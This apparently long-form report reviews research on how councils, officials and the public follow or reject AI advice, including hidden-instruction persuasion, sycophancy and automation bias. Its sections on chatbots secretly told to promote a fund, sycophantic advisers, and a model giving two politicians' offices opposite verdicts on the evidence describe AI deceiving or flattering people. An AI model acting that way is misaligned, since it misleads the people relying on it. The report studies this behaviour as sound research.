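The last premise is that the council has no other source of information. Suppose the town's engineer catches half of all bad projects and never rejects a good one. If the adviser keeps to its rule, the engineer removes 15 of the 30 bad projects, and the town gains 150 million. But an adviser that takes the engineer into account can recommend 60 bad projects instead of 30. The engineer removes 30 of them, and the council approves 30 good and 30 bad projects as before. The adviser has too few bad projects to make up the difference only if the engineer catches more than four in seven of them.

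A stricter standard can work better than a weak second opinion. If the council insisted on 75 per cent confidence, the adviser could add only 10 bad projects to the 30 good ones, and the town would gain 200 million. That standard is hard to keep to, because a project with a 60 per cent chance of being good is still worth approving.

### Chatbots with instructions to promote one option

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows how far a chatbot with a hidden instruction can move people, who do not apply Bayes' rule to every recommendation. In the experiment, 2,300 online participants invested play money that they could exchange for a few real pounds. Each participant decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index.

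One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3 per cent. For someone investing 50 units a period, the first fund was better whatever the market did, since 48 × 0.91 is 43.7 and 44 × 0.97 is 42.7. For anyone investing 67 units or more, the second was better. The right choice therefore didn't depend on a person's attitude to risk, but it wasn't obvious. Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund.

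Other participants first exchanged messages with an adviser. In one version, the adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. In another, the same chatbot appeared as a service of the participant's bank. In a third, the adviser was another participant who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
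|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending only on which fund it was told to promote. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model 1,000 times which fund was better, without telling it to promote one, it answered correctly 99 per cent of the time.

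If the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund half the time, about 61 per cent of people would choose well, slightly fewer than with no advice. Its advice made people's choices depend far more on the chatbot without improving them on average.

Telling people about the bank's interest did not help. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but they did not know which fund would earn it, so they could not tell which way to correct the advice. Council members who learned that the mayor's office wanted the wall would be in a better position, because they could look harder at the case for it.

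The reason the chatbot was more effective than the paid participants is less clear. Both used similar arguments, such as comparing fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for a considerable share of the difference. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations, so it may have favoured its own style. In a smaller test, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but were still less effective.

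### Persuasion by volume

On political questions, AI systems can be more persuasive than some of the world's best debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then paired them with an AI system or a person who tried to change their minds by text. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

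A shift of this size can decide votes. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader. The AI systems' lead was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. An AI system replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length in a second study, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than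 the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders made things up.

For a council, this suggests that a long report with many figures can persuade members by its length. A page limit would reduce that effect, but members would also learn less. People who talked to the slower AI system said they had learned less from it, and they were probably right if most of the extra claims were true.

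When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a council votes sooner than that after reading a report, and a wall it has built stays up even if its members return to their earlier opinions.

Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. These results don't show that the AI systems led people to worse conclusions, because political opinions and donations have no right answer, unlike the choice in the fund experiment.

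### Whether wording alone can do harm

An adviser might word accurate information in a way that leads people to decide badly, even if it isn't trying to persuade them. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this "rhetorical misalignment". They gave questions from the United States medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer.

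The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but an average of 2.81 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. In one case, a participant changed a correct answer after the AI suggested that earwax might be causing hearing loss the patient hadn't noticed.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with people can't establish their conclusion that wording alone can lead people to worse decisions, because no participant read the same facts in a neutral wording. Some of the analyses were also wrong, and participants with a correct answer abandoned it more often when the model's answer was incorrect (10.3 per cent of the time) than when it was correct (5.6 per cent).

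Cheng and colleagues separated wording from content by having a language model imitate two readers, a rational one who followed Bayes' rule and one with common human biases. Different models each worded the same facts for both readers. When a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worded them, the biased reader got 74.0 per cent of the questions right and the rational one 80.1 per cent. With the larger models, the difference was not significant. For GPT-5.1 it was 0.4 points, but it grew to 3 points when the model also chose which facts to include.

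These readers are simulated, so the figures are only weak evidence about how people would respond. They suggest that a council with a capable adviser should worry less about whether the adviser writes "lives saved" or "deaths" than about which facts it selects.

### An adviser that agrees with the council

An AI adviser could also steer a council by agreeing with it. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and support what they already think. If a council favoured the wall, a sycophantic adviser might describe towns where walls had worked and omit those where they had failed.

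*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in how the data people see is selected. The AI picks examples that fit the user's theory instead of examples typical of the world. Each example is true, but even a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample could become more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

The largest experiment on actual decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), produced a quite different result. About 1,500 Americans were each given ten tasks from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money with a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by 5,000 dollars but cause 10 per cent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for a few minutes with a chatbot, which learned their leaning from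 the opening message.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of its points supported the user's leaning, but it still moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. People also made smaller errors in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push the two sides further apart.

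A likely explanation is that people had already thought of most of the arguments for their own side. The other 38 per cent of the chatbot's points were more likely to be new to them, and so had more influence.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot told to help users feel confident about the option they were leaning towards. The share of its points supporting that option rose to 77 per cent, and it had no detectable effect on choices compared with having no chatbot. It improved accuracy less than the ordinary chatbot but made people more certain of their decisions. A council with such an adviser would lose the benefit of advice and might not notice.

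The evidence on personal conflicts is less reassuring. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this work compared a flattering AI with a deliberately unflattering one. That comparison can't show whether people would have behaved better without AI.

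Council members may resemble people in a personal conflict more than participants who had formed a leaning a minute earlier. Members who have promised voters a wall have reputations to protect, and they may pay more attention to the 62 per cent of points that support their position. No experiment has tested this with a real council.

### AI advice that reduces human biases

AI advice can also protect people from the kinds of mistakes that politicians and officials make. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States questions designed to trigger well-known biases. Some answered without help, and others had to consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first.

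| Bias and how BIT measured it | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: more people keep a worse meeting room if they have already paid for all of it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: more people abandon the better route to the airport after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: a random number changes the typical guess of daily births in the United States | About 24,000 | About 2,000 |
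| Decoy: fewer people choose the cheap subscription once the list includes a pointless expensive one | About 10 points | About 30 points |

The chatbot reduced the first three biases and increased the fourth. In the decoy question, a magazine offered online access at a low price, or print and online access at a higher one. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription at the higher price, which nobody had a good reason to buy. In BIT's tests, the chatbot could recognise the print-only offer as a trick to make the combined one look good, and still recommend the combined one because it compared so well.

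A flood report can contain a decoy too. Including the expensive stone-faced wall from the voting example would make the plain wall look like a bargain. An AI adviser might point out this effect to the council and still rank the plain wall higher because of the decoy.

BIT also tried a chatbot that asked people questions instead of giving answers, but it did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost or outcome biases. When participants later answered similar questions on sunk costs and decoys without a chatbot, those who had used one did no better or worse than the rest, so the benefits had not lasted. This suggests a council would need such help with every decision.

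These results are less certain than they look in the table. Answering took longer with the chatbot, and only 70 per cent of the people who had to use it finished, compared with 94 per cent of those without it. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference in completion rates could greatly shrink or reverse some of the effects.

### Chatbots inside governments

It is hard to find out how much of this happens in real governments. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, looked into the question in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) presents the results as preliminary.

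AlgorithmWatch asked the German government for the questions that several ministers had asked chatbots. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his role as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, typically asking for two or three more ideas, then repeating this. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this as private use, although a minister's thinking about digital policy is hard to separate from his job.

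AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models respond to requests an official might make. In one test, a policy analyst asked a model to answer emails from the offices of two German politicians, both asking whether the evidence favoured strong regulation of AI. The model replied to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the evidence favoured strong rules, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution, with medium confidence stated in both replies.

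Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries, one about powerful companies, the other about the burden of regulation. The model may have responded to those worries rather than the names. Either way, each office would have received its own opinion back, presented as an assessment of the evidence, and neither would have known about the answer the other received.

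Another test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that an opponent would make this argument. Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be good if it has convinced an opponent.

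These tests were small and did not measure how often such reversals occur. In other cases the models gave similar answers to both sides, or identified the request as seeking support for a particular view. Marsh recommends that officials try several versions of a question, which would at least have exposed the contradiction between the two emails.

The best-known claim that a chatbot shaped a government's policy concerns the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025. Outside observers worked out a formula that produced the published rates, noticed that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, and inferred that officials had used a chatbot. Marsh repeats the claim but calls it "admittedly unprovable". The match is weak evidence because the formula is simple enough for a person to have thought of it, and its simplicity may also be why chatbots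 suggest it.

A record of the officials' questions could settle such a dispute, but governments have released very few such records. The magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

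## When people follow AI advice and when they reject it

Even a full record of what officials asked a chatbot would not show how much they relied on its answers. Suppose three members of the flood town's council vote for the wall after their AI adviser recommends it. Anna wanted a wall before she opened the report. Ben preferred the wetland but changed his mind after he read that it would hold back too little water in a severe flood and confirmed this with the town's engineer. Carla voted for the wall because the adviser ranked it first. Anna already agreed with the adviser, and its reasons persuaded Ben. Only Carla deferred to it, because she adopted its conclusion without judging its reasons.

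Carla may still have voted better than she would have alone, if the adviser's ranking was sound and fitted her priorities. Researchers therefore count two kinds of mistake: following wrong advice (overreliance) and rejecting correct advice (underreliance).

Underreliance gets less attention but can do as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead.

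### How researchers measure reliance

In most experiments on AI advice, participants give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this sequence in 20 of them. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who changed their answer to match the advice from people who already agreed with it. Anna would not count as following the adviser, since she had already chosen the wall.

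When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the adviser's figure:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a member guesses that the wall would prevent 2.5 million of flood damage a year. The adviser says 3.5 million, and she settles on 2.8 million. Her weight of advice is (2.8 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2.5), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. When the answer is a choice between options, researchers measure the share of people who switch to the adviser's option after first choosing another.

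Neither measure distinguishes Ben from Carla, because both switched to the wall. As with the careful and hasty councils, an experimenter can tell them apart only by including some wrong advice, which Ben will follow less often than Carla.

Asking people how much they trust an AI system is a poor substitute for these tests. As Raees and Papangelis explain, someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it only because it tends to agree with them. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, so we know much less about how people with years of experience use AI advice.

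All of this requires a right answer, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements, which have no agreed standard of correctness. An experimenter could plant a mistake in the flood forecast and see who noticed, but could not do the same with a judgement about how much a family's attachment to its street should count.

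### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Three older lines of research seem to contradict one another. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it doesn't report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it didn't flag. They also followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

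Researchers call the missed events errors of omission and the wrong actions errors of commission. Nearly all recent experiments on AI advice test only errors of commission, because it is easier to show people a wrong recommendation than to record what they failed to think of. A council might make an error of omission if its adviser's report leaves out a landslide risk and no member raises it.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

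Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer advice from algorithms. In one experiment, participants guessed how much a person in a photograph weighed and then saw another estimate. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. In the flood example, a weight of 0.45 would raise the estimate from 2.5 million to 2.95 million, while a weight of 0.30 would raise it to 2.8 million. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, which made their estimates less accurate.

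These findings can all be true because reliance depends on several beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues group them into how accurate the adviser seems, how accurate people think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose. Participants in Logg's experiments had seen no mistakes and could reasonably assume that an algorithm was good with numbers, whereas Dietvorst's participants had just watched one fail. In the flying task, people could see the aid's mistakes only if they kept checking the other instruments, and the aid's good record gave them little reason to.

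A good record can make over-reliance on an AI system worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. So a council could defer to an AI adviser for years without noticing its mistakes, then abandon it after one embarrassing mistake about a flood, even if it still forecast better than anyone else in town.

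### Following a chatbot that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiments on following chatbots. The two Wharton School researchers gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

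In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with equal confidence. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

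| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so the 80 per cent figure counts people who would have said 10 cents anyway as having followed the chatbot. We can estimate the chatbot's own effect by assuming that it made no difference to people who didn't consult it. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 points overall, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of puzzles, so accuracy fell by about 27 points where they did. Of every 100 people who consulted a wrong chatbot, about 80 gave its answer, but only about 27 more were wrong than would have been without it. Many of the others who gave its answer may have deferred too, but they would have been wrong anyway.

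People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 among those working alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly lower their confidence. A council member's certainty after reading an AI analysis may therefore be weak evidence that the analysis is right.

Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", although they accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw contrasts human experts, who know one field and are not always available, with AI, which covers every subject and shows few signs of doubt. This is a plausible reason people stop checking, but the experiments didn't test it, since the chatbot never expressed doubt.

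### Payment, feedback and deadlines

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also solved one puzzle without a chatbot.

| Result | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
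|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong, if they consulted it | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with a right chatbot available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with a wrong chatbot available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people much better at rejecting wrong advice and slightly more likely to follow right advice. But people who received them also did much better on the puzzle without a chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy relative to that puzzle by about 12 points among people with neither payment nor feedback, and by about 19 points among people with both. This comparison is imprecise because it uses a single puzzle per person, but it gives no sign that payment and feedback protected people from the harm. Everyone who received payment also received feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

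Another experiment gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to make people rely on the chatbot more, but it did not clearly do so. People with a deadline consulted the chatbot on 50 per cent of puzzles, and people without one on 54 per cent. When the chatbot was wrong, those with a deadline followed it 72 per cent of the time, and those without one 75 per cent.

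The deadline made people worse at finding the right answer themselves. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one about 20 per cent of the time. Under the deadline, they did so only 6 per cent of the time. A rushed council might likewise sense that a flood forecast is wrong but not have time to work out a better one.

Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoy difficult thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. A town that picks its most enthusiastic member to handle the AI adviser may be choosing the person least likely to question it.

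### How puzzles differ from projects

A council choosing between a wall and a wetland can't check advice as easily as someone solving a puzzle for 20 cents. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can work out in seconds that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, but a council can't check a forecast of flood damage in 2070 that way. The council also can't get feedback after each decision, as the paid participants did, because it may take decades to learn whether the wall was worth building. Councils might therefore defer more than the experiments suggest.

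Other differences suggest that council members would defer less. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that mislead people's intuition, and their chatbot's wrong answers matched the intuitive ones. A wrong flood forecast might instead conflict with what residents remember about the last flood. Council members also have weeks to decide, staff to consult and opponents with a reason to look for mistakes. Most importantly, they often have strong opinions about a project before they see any advice, and may have made promises to voters about it, while people solving a puzzle have no such commitment to an answer.

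The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, which no town would knowingly accept. If an adviser were wrong only 1 time in 20, council members would have fewer chances to catch an error and, if Lyell and Coiera are right, would check less carefully. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often councils would defer, but they do show that people can follow wrong advice on a question they could have answered themselves.

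### Officials, soldiers and politicians

Experiments with government workers have produced less alarming but more complicated results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a personnel decision at a school with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, while other information contradicted that advice. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

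In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants followed advice more often when it fitted a stereotype about a person's group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it among the 1,345 civil servants in their last experiment. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. That explanation is reasonable but untested, so the study does not show that officials follow advice because it fits their stereotypes.

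Officials may still favour advice that fits their professional judgement. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. People who accept mostly what they already believed are hard to mislead, but they also learn little from an adviser.

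People can respond to an algorithm differently in daily work than in an experiment. Staff in the Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the algorithm's results, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Unlike the police officers in an experiment, they had heavy workloads and sometimes managers who discouraged changes. The figure doesn't show how many of the results were wrong.

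Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

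Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Both figures are far below the 80 per cent in the chatbot experiment. One likely reason is that everyone in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Another is that the experiment counted only people who switched answers, not those who had made the same mistake on their own.

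Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the aversion, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The public sample's 1,592 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which its members would have seen any AI advice.

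The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing as when they read that it was still in testing, and it mattered little whether the adviser was an AI or a person. How well tested the adviser was made little difference to the young members of the public.

The academy teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making, so training may explain the difference. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using chatbots in between. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they accept that they can't prove that training was the cause.

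The most relevant evidence on elected politicians comes from a study of how they read figures, with no AI adviser involved. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing attitudes, and more evidence increased this bias, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On a controversial flood wall, the main risk may be that members judge advice by whether it fits their views, and so reject good advice or accept bad advice. They are more likely to behave like Carla on other agenda items, such as a drainage contract nobody has an opinion about.

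### Advisers that stay silent or give different reasons

An adviser's behaviour over many decisions can also change how people respond to it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI adviser that sometimes declines to give advice. They asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. For roughly half the participants, the adviser gave advice on every decision. For the others, it answered "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The study measured how often people switched to the adviser's option on the last two decisions.

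The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the roughly 30 per cent who rated themselves highest, those whose adviser had sometimes stayed silent accepted its advice 53 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those whose adviser always spoke. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the adviser that sometimes stayed silent (68 per cent compared with 73), but that difference could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict the effect.

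Silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it produced an increase. Self-rated experts with the constant adviser accepted its corrections to their wrong answers 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Acceptance did not fall among those with the adviser that stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that repeatedly weighing up advice is tiring. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort with the quieter adviser, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

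The adviser's recommendations were always sound, so the experiment can't show whether silence also makes people more willing to follow bad advice. That matters for a council because an adviser that indicates when it can't help may seem more reliable when it does give advice. In the experiment, the silences were random and carried no information about the quality of the remaining advice.

People may also care about an adviser's reasons separately from its conclusion. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, "right" means fitting a person's own values, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. They showed 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers then replied. For someone who valued friendship above achievement, they might reply as follows:

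| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the person's values and conclusion | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only the conclusion | Go to the party | It will help your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the values | Stay at home | A lasting friendship doesn't require you to exhaust yourself | 40% |

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, they most often picked the one that argued from their own values for the opposite conclusion, perhaps because it gave them something new to think about. But when two advisers both recommended the option that participants' values favoured, participants showed no detectable preference for the one whose reasons also fitted those values. A council that wants relocation because it is safer might likewise accept an adviser that recommends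 it because the land is valuable. On the next project, that adviser could use the same reason to recommend something the council would hate.

Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they followed its advice. They inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The clearest result is that participants declined all three advisers more often when the adviser would act for them (38 per cent of choices) than when they would only be consulting it (12 per cent).

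### What changes in a group

Unlike nearly all these participants, the members of a council decide together. Few experiments have tested whether several people are more likely than one to notice a mistake, and their results are discouraging. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave a simulated flying task to people working alone and in pairs. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss what the computer failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions.

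Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues used a task closer to government in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023). Participants worked alone or in a group to predict whether defendants would commit another crime, with recommendations from an AI model. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Groups were also willing to give the AI more of the credit for correct decisions.

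Shared responsibility may explain part of this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people working alone made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Council members can leave the reading to one another, and voters rarely know who read the analysis. Party discipline could concentrate the risk further, because if four members vote as their leader advises, the council's reliance on the AI depends largely on whether the leader read it.

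Dissent has the opposite effect. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same obviously wrong answer, and they gave that answer too about a third of the time. When just one other person answered correctly, they conformed about a quarter as often. The experiments didn't involve AI, and an error in a flood model is much harder to spot than a wrong answer about the length of a line. But the result suggests that one member who openly questions the adviser could make it easier for others to do so, even if that member doesn't persuade them at first.

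### How much councils already rely on staff and analysis

Deference to an AI adviser would be nothing new if councils already accepted almost everything their human advisers recommended. English planning committees are a useful comparison because they vote on officers' recommendations. Councils also delegate well over nine in ten planning decisions to officers. National statistics include the number of these delegated decisions but not how often committees reject officers' advice, so there is no reliable national rejection rate to compare with an AI adviser's.

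Even if the rate of disagreement were known, it would be hard to interpret. Committees mostly see large or disputed applications, where disagreement is more likely than in an average case, but self-censorship by officers would make it less likely.

Planning appeals give some evidence about whether councillors are right when they reject officers' advice. In *Refused for Good Reason?* (2018), Lichfields, a planning consultancy that works for developers, studied appeals over larger housing schemes. Government inspectors overturned about 65 per cent of refusals that went against officers' advice, compared with about 40 per cent of those that followed it. This suggests officers predicted the inspectors' decisions better than councillors did. But developers choose which refusals to appeal against, and inspectors apply planning policy much as officers do, so the figures can't show whether residents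 would have been happier if the homes had been built.

Conventional cost-benefit analysis has often had little influence on politicians. In *Does Benefit/Cost-Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (2015), Jonas Eliasson and colleagues examined how Norway and Sweden selected road projects. In Norway, neither the benefits nor the costs of a project seemed to affect whether it was chosen. In Sweden, benefit-cost ratios strongly affected civil servants' choices, especially for expensive projects, but only weakly affected politicians' choices. Eliasson and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the Swedish planning process, which required the transport agency to use cost-benefit analysis to produce a ranked list.

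Karine Nyborg's interviews with members of the Norwegian parliament's transport committee, in *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1998), help explain this. Most of the members used benefit-cost ratios to pick out projects that deserved a closer political look, rather than to rank projects.

An AI adviser might have more influence than these analyses because it can answer a member's questions and argue for its recommendation, and chatbots that promote one side can be very persuasive. Yet the Scandinavian results are a reason to doubt that politicians will defer to a number just because a computer produced it. Staff may be more likely to defer, since the analysis in Sweden mostly influenced civil servants, who drew up the list before the politicians changed it. If an AI adviser's ranking influences staff in the same way, politicians could feel free to reject its advice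 while choosing from a list that already follows it.

### Conditions that raise or lower deference

No experiment has varied all these conditions with a real council, so the ratings below describe how well the evidence supports each effect in general. All the ratings would be lower for decisions on public projects.

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser has been accurate for a long time | Raises deference and reduces checking | Moderate: many experiments, mostly with older automated systems |
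| People have seen the adviser make a mistake | Lowers deference, even if the adviser is still better than a person | Moderate: several experiments with statistical models |
| People believe in their own expertise | Lowers deference, including to good advice | Moderate: consistent across several kinds of task |
| People trust AI | Raises deference to wrong advice | Moderate: three experiments, but only a correlation |
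| The advice fits what people already think | Raises acceptance | Moderate: found in police officers and politicians, with mixed results on stereotypes |
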